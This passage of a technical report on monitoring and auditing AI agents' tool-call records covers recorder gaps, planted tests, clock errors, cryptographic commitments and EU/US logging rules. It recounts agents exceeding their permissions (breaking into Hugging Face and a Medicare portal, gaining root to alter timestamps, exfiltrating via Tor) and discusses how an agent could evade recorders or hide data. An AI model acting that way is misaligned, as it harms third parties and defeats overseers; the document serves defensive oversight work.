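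Neither method reveals a call that never received a number. A call may go unnumbered because the harness has a bug that skips some calls, a script uses the agent's login directly, or an intruder controls the recorder and numbers only harmless calls. An intruder might also imitate the recorder. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Axios does not report that they used those credentials to send false data. If a stolen credential is enough to send a heartbeat, regular heartbeats are weak evidence that the recorder is still working.

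A monitor at the model interface can also detect missing records without sequence numbers, because harnesses such as Codex normally resend earlier calls with each prompt. If `call_c2` appears in a later prompt but not in the monitor's log, the monitor lost the original. This check covers only calls that the harness put into the conversation.

### Comparing two capture points

To find calls that one recorder never numbered, the monitor needs records from somewhere else. Suppose it has two sets of records for one week's calls to the ticket company's MCP server. The harness recorded 980 calls, the server recorded 950, and 940 appear in both:

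| | Server has a record | Server has no record |
|---|---|---|
| Harness has a record | 940 | 40 |
| Harness has no record | 10 | Unknown |

Together they recorded 940 + 40 + 10 = 990 different calls. The *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*, which biologists use to count wild animals, gives a value for the unknown cell. A biologist marks some fish in a lake, releases them, and later checks what share of a new catch has marks. Here, the harness has 940 of the server's 950 calls, or 98.9%. If it recorded the same share of all calls, the total is

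$$\hat N = \frac{980 \times 950}{940} \approx 990.4.$$

The estimate is therefore that both missed 0.4 calls, or probably none. If its assumptions hold, the random error is only about one call.

The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that the two recorders miss calls independently. Suppose a program on the agent's machine made another 100 calls with the same login, outside the harness, and the server's log did not cover them. The real total would be 1,090, but the counts would still be 980, 950 and 940, giving the same estimate of 990.4. An agent that wants to hide a call has a reason to choose one that both recorders miss.

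Heavy traffic can cause the same error without any bad intent. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls. In quiet periods each recorder catches 99% of them, but in bursts each catches only half:

| | Real calls | Harness | Server | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet periods | 900 | 891 | 891 | 882 | 900 |
| Bursts | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Everything together | 1,000 | 941 | 941 | 907 | 976 |

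The combined records contain 975 different calls, so about one is missing by the estimate from the last row, but the real number is 25. Separate estimates for quiet periods and bursts give the right total. The monitor should therefore group the calls by load, and perhaps by tool and size, before estimating. This helps only if the recorders miss calls independently within each group.

Some arrangements make the two sources dependent. If both parties send their records through the same queue, a call can go missing from both sets when the queue is full. As explained earlier, a harness that marks a request as unsampled may also cause the server to skip its own record.

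Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the harness and the MCP server share no identifier, the monitor may not recognise that two records describe the same call. If it misses 20 of the 940 matches, the estimate rises to 980 × 950 ÷ 920, or about 1,012, which is about 22 more calls than with all 940 matches. The two sources must also cover the same calls, so the harness's file reads and test runs don't belong in this comparison.

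For an investigator, the 50 mismatches are more useful than the estimate, especially the ten calls that only the server recorded.

### Planted test calls

To measure losses more directly, someone can make test calls on a schedule given to the monitor in advance, and the monitor can check whether it receives a record of each.

Suppose all of 3,000 test calls arrive. The loss rate might still be slightly above zero, because a rare fault could have missed all the tests by chance. If each record has an independent chance $p$ of getting lost, the chance that all 3,000 arrive is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

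$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

If 3,000 test calls are made and the monitor records them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on the loss rate is about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one missing call more than 95% of the time. When no test calls are missing, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so 300 tests give 1% and 30,000 give 0.01%. If one of the 3,000 calls is missing, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

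A 0.1% bound on the loss rate would still allow about 18 missing calls among the 17,613 recovered actions of the July intrusion. The bound also applies only to the average rate, and the tests can miss a short outage. If 3,000 tests are spread evenly over 30 days, they run about 14 minutes apart, so a five-minute outage has only about a 35% chance of overlapping with a test.

The bound applies to real calls only if the recorder loses them no more often than test calls. A short test call may fit in one packet. If the network copy loses one packet in 1,000, the monitor will lose about 0.1% of these tests but about 2% of real calls that span 20 packets. Test calls should therefore have the same range of sizes as real ones, use the same tools and routes, and also run when the system is busy.

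An operator or agent that can recognise the tests could let their records through and suppress others. The tests therefore need to look ordinary to everyone except the monitor, which could recognise them by a detail it computes with a secret key, such as a number in a ticket's title. But realistic tests create real tickets that somebody has to clean up, and putting those tickets in a separate project would reveal that they are tests. Creating tickets also requires a login, so the monitor must either hold credentials, losing the advantage of having none, or rely on another party.

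OpenAI is adding "automated probers" to its research systems to regularly test whether its controls work as intended. Its report on the July incident lists them as a planned improvement and gives no results.

### Adding up the delay

Test calls also measure delay, because the monitor knows when each one went out. If the delay is too long, a *delay budget* can show which stage causes it. Here is one for the harness's record of the ticket call, with invented figures:

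| Stage | What happens | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The harness writes the record when the result returns | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Batching | The library sends its records every 5 seconds | 2.5 s | 5 s |
| Transfer | The records travel to the store | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Indexing | The store makes new records searchable every 30 seconds | 15 s | 30 s |
| Reading | The monitor searches for new records every 60 seconds | 30 s | 60 s |
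| Total | | About 48 s | About 97 s |

The network causes almost none of this delay. Sending a batch every second instead of every five would save only two seconds on average, while searching every ten seconds would save 25. A monitor that reads directly from a queue could avoid most of the last two stages.

Capture can take much longer for other calls, because tracing libraries normally send a span only after the operation has ended. If `run_tests.sh` runs for four minutes, the monitor receives nothing about it during that time. A separate record of the request would remove this wait.

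How much delay matters depends on how fast the agent works. In the July intrusion, the 17,600 or so recovered actions took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary that Schneier quotes. That is an average of 2.7 a minute, so a monitor with a ten-minute delay would have been about 27 actions behind. The daily totals that noze reports show how much this varied:

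| Period | Recovered actions | Average per minute | Behind after a ten-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign | 17,613 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 | 53 |

Even the figure for 11 July is an average over quiet and busy hours. If half of that day's actions had happened within two hours, the monitor would have been about 320 actions behind during that time.

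A monitor can't judge from the number of unread actions whether it is too late to help. The times in OpenAI's event table are a better guide. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. Three minutes later, a production machine opened the file and disclosed its configuration. At 05:04, credentials from Hugging Face appeared on the agents' message board. A monitor with a ten-minute delay would have received the record of the upload at 04:45, too late to prevent the disclosure but 19 minutes before the credentials appeared. If it had recognised the danger immediately, someone might have had time to replace the credentials.

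### Late records and late attention

A record can arrive within seconds and still go unread for weeks. To distinguish late data from a late response, the monitor should note four times: when the call happened, when its record became readable, when a person or program first recognised the problem, and when someone acted on it. Several incidents in 2026 involved long delays, which the published accounts mostly attribute to a lack of attention or to decisions.

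#### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 attempts at a cybersecurity exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour.

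The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI says that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. It later searched the transcripts of all 122 runs, so it had records, and nothing in its account suggests that they arrived late. The delay of up to three days occurred because no person or program was checking the records for this behaviour during the runs.

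#### OpenAI's alert of 27 June

Two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI received an alert about a port sweep, a search for open services on a network. Responders traced it to agents that were using the Artifactory package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

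The data arrived soon enough in this case. The alert came the day after agents had obtained administrator access to the server, and the responders correctly identified where the activity came from. But OpenAI responded late, taking the server offline on 5 July, eight days after the alert and only after the agents' traffic had made it unavailable.

An internal team had also observed an agent using the message board in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not recognize the significance of this. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That would be useful, but the June alert came much earlier and nobody stopped the agents in response.

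#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In Australian time:

- The agent entered the portal at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
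- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- The email waited almost 36 hours in an inbox that the agency's staff checked once a day.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the vulnerability.

OpenAI could find the incident in August because it had kept records of the run, so the first delay, of up to 54 days, probably arose because no one had examined them closely. OpenAI then took another 29 days to respond. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that it was better to inform those affected even with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Services Australia therefore received the information late. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email, which suggests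 that the agency's own monitoring had not detected it.

#### Comparing the delays

AISI contained the incident within an hour of the alert, but up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. Infosecurity Magazine compares the one-hour figure with the months that passed in Australia. Those months are counted from the break-in, so the comparable figure for AISI is up to three days, which is still far better.

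Faster delivery of records would probably have changed little in these three cases. Hugging Face's own changes also focus on getting someone to notice alerts. The intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, and a serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day.

Logs can expire before anyone checks them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. It lists other slow discoveries, including a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. If the Medicare portal's logs had lasted 90 days, those from the break-in would have expired on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability.

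### Clock errors

Those dates also mix two time zones. TechRadar reports that Australia was notified after 84 days, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the dates as 18 June and 10 September. But the break-in date is in UTC, while the email's arrival date is in Australian time. The email arrived on 9 September in UTC, so the real delay was about 83 days. A monitor can avoid this error by storing every time in UTC, along with the original value.

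Clocks can also be wrong. A clock that gains 20 microseconds every second is off by 1.7 seconds after a day. If the issue tracker's clock is two seconds slow, the ticket will seem to have been created before the agent asked for it.

The monitor can estimate the difference between two clocks from the calls themselves. In the ticket example, the harness sent its request at 0.118 seconds and received the result at 0.530, while the MCP server recorded 0.204 and 0.471. Let $\theta$ be how far the server's clock is ahead of the harness's. The server cannot receive the request before the harness sends it, and the harness cannot receive the result before the server returns it:

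$$0.204 - \theta \ge 0.118 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.471 - \theta \le 0.530.$$

So $\theta$ lies between −0.059 and 0.086 seconds. Each further call gives another range, and the true value must lie in all of them as long as the clocks don't drift apart. If the ranges don't overlap, a clock has changed or a timestamp is wrong.

An agent may be able to change timestamps on purpose. During training, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a local test site with a particular "updated" time, which the site's interface did not allow it to set. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, gave itself root access and changed the time through a running process. It was only trying to complete its task, but the same method could falsify a log.

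The monitor should add its own time of receipt to each record. An action can't happen after the monitor has received the record of it, so if the monitor's clock is right, a source time later than the receipt time must be wrong. A source time much earlier than the receipt time is harder to interpret, because the source's clock may be wrong or the record may have waited for hours in a buffer.

### Duplicates

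A sender that gets no acknowledgement will usually send the record again, even if the first copy arrived. The monitor can discard the second copy if its recorder, series, sequence number and contents all match those of the first.

The monitor should not treat two records as duplicates only because their contents match. The coding agent might make two separate calls to `run_tests.sh` with identical arguments. Similarly, if the MCP client receives no reply to its request for a ticket and sends the request again, the tracker may create two tickets, in which case there should be a record of each request.

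If two records have the same number but different contents, someone may have copied the agent's virtual machine, so that two recorders are using the same series of numbers, or someone may be trying to replace an old record. The monitor should keep both records and investigate.

### Ordering by cause

Even good clocks cannot always establish which of two nearby events came first. The monitor can get a more reliable order from what each event depended on:

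- Within one series, a record with a lower sequence number came first.
- A request comes before its result.
- If the model's prompt contains a result, that result came before the calls in the model's reply.
- An operation comes after the start of the parent span that caused it.

These rules can also be chained. If the prompt that led to the ticket request included the contents of `settings.toml`, the file read came before the ticket, even if their timestamps are in the opposite order.

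Whether a leak was possible can depend on the order of calls and results. Suppose one reply from the model contains two calls, one that reads a password file and one that sends a message to a stranger. The model wrote both calls before it received either result, so it could not have copied the password from that file read into the message, even though the read has the earlier timestamp. The message could still contain the password if it was already in the conversation, or if the message call ran a program that read the file itself.

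When no chain connects two events, the monitor should treat their order as unknown instead of inferring it from timestamps a few milliseconds apart. Two agents working separately will produce many such pairs.

Systems can make these links explicit with a *logical clock*, which counts events instead of seconds. Each participant adds one to its counter at every event and includes the counter in every message. When a participant receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the message's. If the harness sends the ticket request at 43 and the MCP server's counter is at 12, the server records the arrival as 44. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause, but a higher number doesn't mean that one event caused the other, because unrelated events can also have different numbers. MCP doesn't require such a counter, so a monitor will usually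 have to rely on results and trace identifiers.

Late records make it harder to judge a sequence of calls. If the monitor waits five minutes first, most delayed records will have arrived, but the wait adds five minutes to the delay budget. It could instead judge immediately and revise its judgement later. In either case, the stored log should keep records in the order they arrived, since inserting one into the middle would break the log's hash chain. The monitor can sort a separate copy.

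### When the feed stops

If no records arrive for ten minutes, the agent may simply be idle. If the heartbeats have stopped too, the monitor has lost its feed and cannot tell what the agent is doing. It should not report this as a period without activity. A reasonable response would be:

1. *Record the gap.* The monitor writes an entry in its own log with the last sequence number, the last heartbeat and the time.
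2. *Locate the fault.* If every feed stops at once, the problem is probably on the monitor's side. If only one stops, it is more likely to be at that source.
3. *Look for other activity.* The issue tracker or the network may show that the agent is still working.
4. *Contact the operator.* The message should go by a route that doesn't depend on the broken feed, such as a telephone call to someone on duty.
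5. *Pause the agent if the feed stays down.* A monitor outside the path usually can't do this itself, so it needs an agreement with the operator about who will do it and when.
6. *Recover what is left.* When the feed returns, the recorder sends the records it has saved, and the monitor uses the sequence numbers to list those still missing. The log should keep that list permanently.

The time limit in step 5 should depend on what the agent can do. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for urgent alerts applied to a silent feed and the alarm took 90 seconds to sound, an agent could take about 86 actions before the pause at the average pace of the July intrusion, or about 168 at the average pace of 11 July. That may be acceptable for an agent that only reads public documents, but an agent with production credentials should probably stop as soon as the alarm sounds.

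The person on duty may not answer a page, so OpenAI is developing software that ends the evaluation when that happens. The same software could be triggered if records stop arriving, provided that the software runs somewhere the agent can't reach.

Someone also has to notice if the monitor stops. A witness that expects a signed summary every minute can raise the alarm when none arrives. The operator and the monitor can test the whole procedure by disconnecting a feed without warning the staff on duty and timing how long the agent takes to stop.

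## Can an outside body check the record without seeing its contents?

An operator may have a complete, unaltered log and still refuse to show it to an outside auditor. Surapani and colleagues point out that a full log may contain the customer's task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of login tokens, which makes it a valuable target. The operator may also want to protect trade secrets, especially if the auditor works for a rival state. But an auditor who distrusts the operator can't rely on a summary the operator wrote.

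The operator can keep the data and give the auditor only hashes while the agent works. The auditor later asks for the data behind a few of the hashes.

### Committing now and disclosing later

For the ticket call, this would work as follows:

1. When the call ends, a recorder hashes its record and sends the hash to the auditor. The record itself stays with the operator.
2. The auditor stores the hash and the time it arrived.
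3. Months later, the auditor asks for the record behind that hash.
4. The operator hands over the record. The auditor hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash.

If the operator has changed the ticket's title in the meantime, the hashes will differ. A hash used this way is called a *commitment* because it binds the operator to one version of the record without revealing its contents. The operator could still claim to have lost the record, so the two sides should agree in advance that a missing record counts as a failed check.

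In 2019, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, applied the idea to arms control, using North Korea's nuclear sites as its case. The United States wanted a full list, but North Korea had reason to fear that the sites on it would become targets if talks collapsed. In the proposed scheme, North Korea would divide its map into 151,200 grid points and write an entry for each, including the empty ones. It would combine the hashes of the entries in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. If the United States later suspected a site, it would name the grid point, and North Korea would reveal only that entry.

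The empty entries let inspectors check for omissions. An operator could copy this by committing to one entry per minute, including minutes without calls. If the issue tracker's log showed that the agent created ticket T-481 at 09:12, the auditor could ask for that minute's entry, and an empty one would contradict the tracker's log.

Entries can also have layers. In the North Korean example, the outer layer describes the site and contains a hash of the inner layer, which lists warheads and missiles. For a tool call, the operator could first disclose the tool's name and the time of the call, then disclose the arguments only if the auditor had a reason to ask.

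*Mandato* (2026) uses commitments for the sensitive arguments of agents' calls, and claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. However, the auditor can verify this only for records that entered the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) is more careful, and lists both incomplete capture and false tool-call records as threats.

### Calls that are easy to guess

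A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text, and many tool calls are easy to guess. Suppose an agent looks up customers by a six-digit number, and nothing else in the call changes. An auditor could hash all one million possible calls within seconds and find the one that matches.

The solution is to include a secret random value $r$, for example 32 bytes long, in each hash:

$$h = H(r \,\|\, X).$$

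The auditor would now have to guess $r$ as well as the record $X$, which is impossible in practice. The operator stores $r$ and discloses it with the record. Every record needs its own $r$, because otherwise the first disclosure would help the auditor guess all the other records.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a system, now in a few private pilots, that stores a plain SHA-256 hash of each call's arguments, along with their length. Someone who knew the other details of a payment could guess at a short memo and check each guess against the hash. The stored length makes this easier because it rules out guesses of the wrong length.

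In that system, software on the agent's side computes the hash. An auditor can check that the disclosed arguments match the hash, but not that the agent used those arguments. The paper argues that an operator who forges a hash is only forging evidence about itself. That does little to reassure an auditor who suspects the operator is hiding something. The record would be harder to falsify if the recorder computed the hash from the traffic.

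### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed such a recorder for data centres that run AI models. They intend it for international agreements under which a *verifier*, perhaps another state, would want to know that the operator is not running secret workloads and sending out the results. Their Secure Gateway Device would hash the contents of all traffic entering or leaving the data centre.

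Customer traffic normally arrives encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. The device sits between this gateway and the internal network, so it can hash readable text. If the internal traffic is encrypted too, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the operator must keep the session keys with its records.

For outgoing data, the design works like this:

1. *Make random numbers.* The operator and the verifier each pick a random number and commit to it. Then they reveal the numbers and combine them with exclusive-or. In an example with unrealistically short numbers, 1011 from the operator and 0110 from the verifier give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each has committed before learning the other's number. They prepare these numbers in bulk, so packets don't have to wait.
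2. *Clean the packet headers.* A sender can hide messages in header fields whose value is free to choose. By choosing between ports 5000 and 5001, for example, a client sends one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The device overwrites such fields with the random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program.
3. *Fix the timing.* Gaps between packets can also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
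4. *Hash the contents.* A processor that the verifier trusts computes one hash for each group of packets.
5. *Send the hashes.* They travel to the verifier over a separate fibre. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on this fibre, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator also re-times the hashes, in case the processor uses their timing to signal the verifier. A further splitter lets the verifier check that the operator has not altered them.
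6. *Answer challenges.* When the verifier names a hash, the operator looks up the prompts and outputs behind it and sends them to a separate, secured facility. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the packets and compares the hashes. The verifier learns the outcome but doesn't read the text.

No single processor in the device needs the trust of both sides, because each side can check the other's components through the splitters.

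The device is in the data path because the parts that clean and re-time packets must also forward them. Only the observation through splitters is passive.

A monitor that didn't need to prevent hidden messages could compute the hashes from a passive copy instead, but packets missing from the copy would make an honest operator fail some checks. If each hash covers 100 packets and the copy loses 1 in 1,000 at random, about 9.5% of the hashes will match nothing the operator has.

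#### Guessing the hashed text

Cankaya and colleagues, who don't rely on a secret random value, recommend sending at least ten *tokens* (words or parts of words) per message, or hashing about 100 packets together. A model's answer often reaches the customer one token at a time. If the device hashed each of these messages separately, and they contained nothing else unpredictable, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and compare the results to recover the answer. With a specialised chip and a month of computing, it could recover any meaningful text shorter than about seven tokens.

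This works better for prose than for tool calls. The customer lookup might be 50 tokens long and still have only a million possible versions. If an agent makes so few calls that a group contains only one, the group is as easy to guess as the call. The operator's software could add a random value to every message, but a random field is also a good place to hide data, and the device is supposed to prevent that. The jointly made numbers wouldn't help, because the verifier knows them.

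### How many records to check

Suppose the operator has misreported a share $p$ of its records, and the verifier checks $k$ of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges, which detect misreporting of 0.1% with a probability of about 96%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The share of false records matters a great deal:

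| Share of records misreported | Chance that 3,200 challenges find one |
|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 27% |
| 0.001% | 3% |

Random checks therefore suit a rule that someone can break only on a large scale, such as a limit on training large models. But if an agent makes 100,000 calls and the operator falsifies the record of one, 3,200 random challenges have only about a 3% chance of finding it. An auditor with a lead, such as the tracker's entry for T-481, should ask for the matching record directly.

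The operator must not be able to predict which records the verifier will check, and it may also suspect the verifier of picking records for their commercial value. Using a public source of random numbers to choose the records could address both concerns. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests this method for choosing which missile silos a state should show to satellites. For tool calls, the operator would have to send its hashes before the random number appeared, or it could prepare clean records for the calls it knew the verifier would choose.

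### Storage, cost and assumptions

The operator has to keep everything it might need to disclose. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. If every token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes, the operator has to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, one copy would cost about €22.5 million, which the team puts at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. That figure excludes the machines needed to run the drives. But the estimate assumes no compression and very wasteful messages, so the real volume could be far smaller.

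The verifier would need 200 petabytes for the hashes if the device hashed every message separately. Hashing 100 messages together would reduce this to 2 petabytes.

The device should be cheap. Such a data centre would send out about 320 Gbit/s, and the team calculates that a programmable chip costing around $4,000 could hash about 410 Gbit/s using 13% of its logic. It expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts.

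Nobody has built and tested the whole device yet. The team's Python simulation ran at only about 39 Mbit/s. The team cites hardware built by other researchers as evidence that header cleaning can keep up with 100 Gbit/s links.

The design also depends on some demanding assumptions, most importantly that all traffic passes through the device. Someone therefore has to supervise the site physically and look for extra cables and radio transmitters. The device can't stop any signals sent through power lines or heat.

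Another unsolved problem is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers by choosing between slightly different outputs. Rerunning the model would expose most of these choices, but the verifier must tolerate some variation because rounding differs slightly between runs. The team estimates that this tolerance allows about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. In a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights in under three days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this hidden capacity.

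### Taps that keep samples instead of hashes

In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose a different use of network taps. The taps would sit inside the data centre, between servers or even individual chips, and record a random sample of the data itself. They are one of six "layers" of verification, which also include security features in the chips and protection for whistleblowers.

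Sampling is necessary because the links carry too much data to record in full. A link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between chips are faster still, and tapping them could require redesigning the hardware around the chips.

| | Secure Gateway Device | Taps proposed by Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Edge of the data centre | Between servers or chips inside it |
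| What the recorder keeps | Hashes covering all contents | A random sample of the data |
| What it needs from the operator later | The original data behind each chosen hash | Decryption keys, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Main unsolved problem | Hidden messages in model outputs | Working out from the sample which programs ran |

If a tap keeps 1% of the traffic, a particular tool call has only about a 1% chance of being in the sample, and nobody can recover the rest from the tap. Hashes cover every call, so an auditor can decide what to examine after an incident, but the hashes are useless if the operator has lost or destroyed the data.

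Baker and colleagues also look for ways to reduce what the operator has to store. The operator could keep only records whose hashes fall within a certain range, which should amount to a random sample. However, it could also make tiny changes to a record until the hash fell inside or outside the range as it chose. Baker and colleagues think it more practical for the verifier to choose among hashes the operator has already supplied.

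Since a tap inside a data centre could be used for spying or sabotage, both sides would have to agree on a simple, open design, scan the devices for hidden additions, and take some of them apart.

### Who reads the disclosed data?

If an auditor wants only three records out of a thousand, its staff could read them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts each record with its own key, so the operator can hand over three keys without exposing the rest. However, the keys for each period all come from one master key, so a court that obtained the master key could open every record from that period.

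For larger checks, Baker and colleagues suggest a *trusted cluster*. The verifier supplies and protects the computers, while the operator controls the surrounding room and limits what information leaves it, perhaps to only whether the records passed the test.

Another option is a processor that shields its memory from the machine's owner. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an auditing agent runs on such a processor and reads the operator's files. It checks each file against a list of hashes that the operator signed beforehand, and stops if one doesn't match. The outside party receives only a signed result. Both sides have to trust the processor, and Baker and colleagues are wary of that. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

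Software can also calculate with encrypted data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) presents SealCall, in which an outside service computes a risk score for a tool call without decrypting the call. Only the user's side can read the score, and that side decides whether the call goes ahead. This suits an operator that wants outside advice, but an auditor who distrusts the operator would learn nothing from it.

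An auditor who holds only hashes also can't warn anyone about a harmful call in progress. To allow such warnings, the operator could let the auditor read a few harmless details immediately. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* describes software that shares the domain of an email address but not the name before it, and whether a payee is on an approved list but not who the payee is. Such filters are easy to get wrong. An early version was supposed to remove identifiers from file paths, but it let `patient-record-778812` through because the number was attached to other text. The software now removes the whole file name.

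### From a data centre to one agent

The basic method of exchanging hashes and disclosing the contents later is easy to use for a single agent. The hashes of all 17,613 recovered actions in the July intrusion would take only about 560 kilobytes. One hash per call, each with its own random value, would be better than one hash per group of packets. At the edge of a model provider's data centre, a group could contain messages from many customers, and checking one call would mean disclosing all of them to the facility.

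Deletion is harder to manage because the operator may have to delete customer data before an auditor asks for it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the contents of old records but keeps their hashes, much like Sharif's tombstones. The operator can then prove that a record existed but can no longer answer a challenge about its contents. The auditor therefore has to challenge records before the agreed deletion date, and the operator has to keep any challenged record until the check is finished.

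Running a model again can show whether it would have produced a particular tool call from a given conversation. This could expose a harness that invented a call and attributed it to the model. But the facility can't check a result by repeating the call, because repeating the ticket request would create a second ticket, and the package registry may have changed since the test run. The auditor still needs the other party's records to check results.

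What the hashes cover depends on where the tapped boundary lies. In the running example, the operator's harness and the model provider are in different places:

| Event | Device at the model provider's edge | Device at the edge of the operator's network |
|---|---|---|
| File read | Request and reported result | The same, within the encrypted exchange with the model |
| Test run | Request and reported result | The same, within the encrypted exchange with the model |
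| Package download | Only what the script printed | The connection to the registry |
| Ticket | Request and reported result | The exchange with the model and the MCP messages |

The harness encrypts its own traffic, so the device in the last column would hash encrypted data. The operator would have to save the session keys to make any later check possible.

If the model, the harness and the tools are all in one data centre, calls between them never reach a device at its edge. In the July incident, a Secure Gateway Device around OpenAI's systems would have hashed the commands the agents sent to the outside sandbox, but not the messages they exchanged through the internal package server. Taps between the servers could have sampled those messages, but they would still miss a harness opening a file on its own disk.

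## What do laws and official guidance require of these records?

An auditor who holds only hashes needs the operator to disclose the underlying data, and the operator may refuse unless a contract or law requires disclosure. Four official texts in the EU and the US come closest to creating such a duty, but none requires anyone other than the operator to keep the record.

The EU's AI Act binds companies. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a White House memorandum known as M-26-14, sets the logging rules for the US government's own systems. Three US agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents in October 2026. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, has published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling their access.

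| Text | Who is bound | What the log should cover | Minimum retention | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Events that help people find risks and monitor the system | 6 months | None |
| M-26-14 | US federal agencies | Logins, network connections, access to data, changes of privilege | 6 months searchable, 12 months retrievable | None from the agency |
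| October 2026 practices | Nobody | Tool calls, reasoning and activity at four layers | No figure reported | From the agent |
| NCCoE concept paper | Nobody | Agents' actions and intent, posed as a question | None | None |

### The EU's AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. The coding agent in the running example would probably not count as one.

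Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It doesn't mention tool calls or say how detailed the log must be. It lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

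Article 19 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. If the coding agent were a high-risk system, neither company would have to obtain the ticket server's log from the third company that runs it.

These articles do not require a separate recorder or a tamper-evident log. Under Article 21, an authority can demand the provider's logs, but it would receive only what the provider had kept. Because Article 12 requires the system itself to support logging, an outside copy could supplement the system's log but probably not replace it. Article 12 also doesn't require the record to be written before the action, so Sharif's rule that the record must come first goes beyond the law.

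These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law delayed them until 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

### M-26-14 and CISA's architecture

Vought's memorandum replaced one from 2021 that required agencies to keep vast quantities of logs without a clear use for them. The new rules cover systems that agencies own or operate and those that contractors run for them, but not national security systems.

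An agency's logs must be enough to determine which identity performed an operation, which network addresses communicated, and which data someone accessed, changed or destroyed. These requirements mostly cover effects rather than tool calls. If an agency ran the coding agent, its logs would have to identify the account that created the ticket, but the memorandum does not require them to include the model's request or the result the model received. AI appears in the memorandum only as a threat and as a tool for analysing logs.

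Logs must be *searchable* for six months, so that analysts can use them immediately. They must be *retrievable* for a year, which allows for a preparatory step such as moving them out of an archive. However, a table at the end of the memorandum requires only three months of searchable logs for "Advanced", the highest level that agencies have a deadline to reach. Six months is the safer reading, because an agency that relied on the table alone would fall short of the memorandum's baseline.

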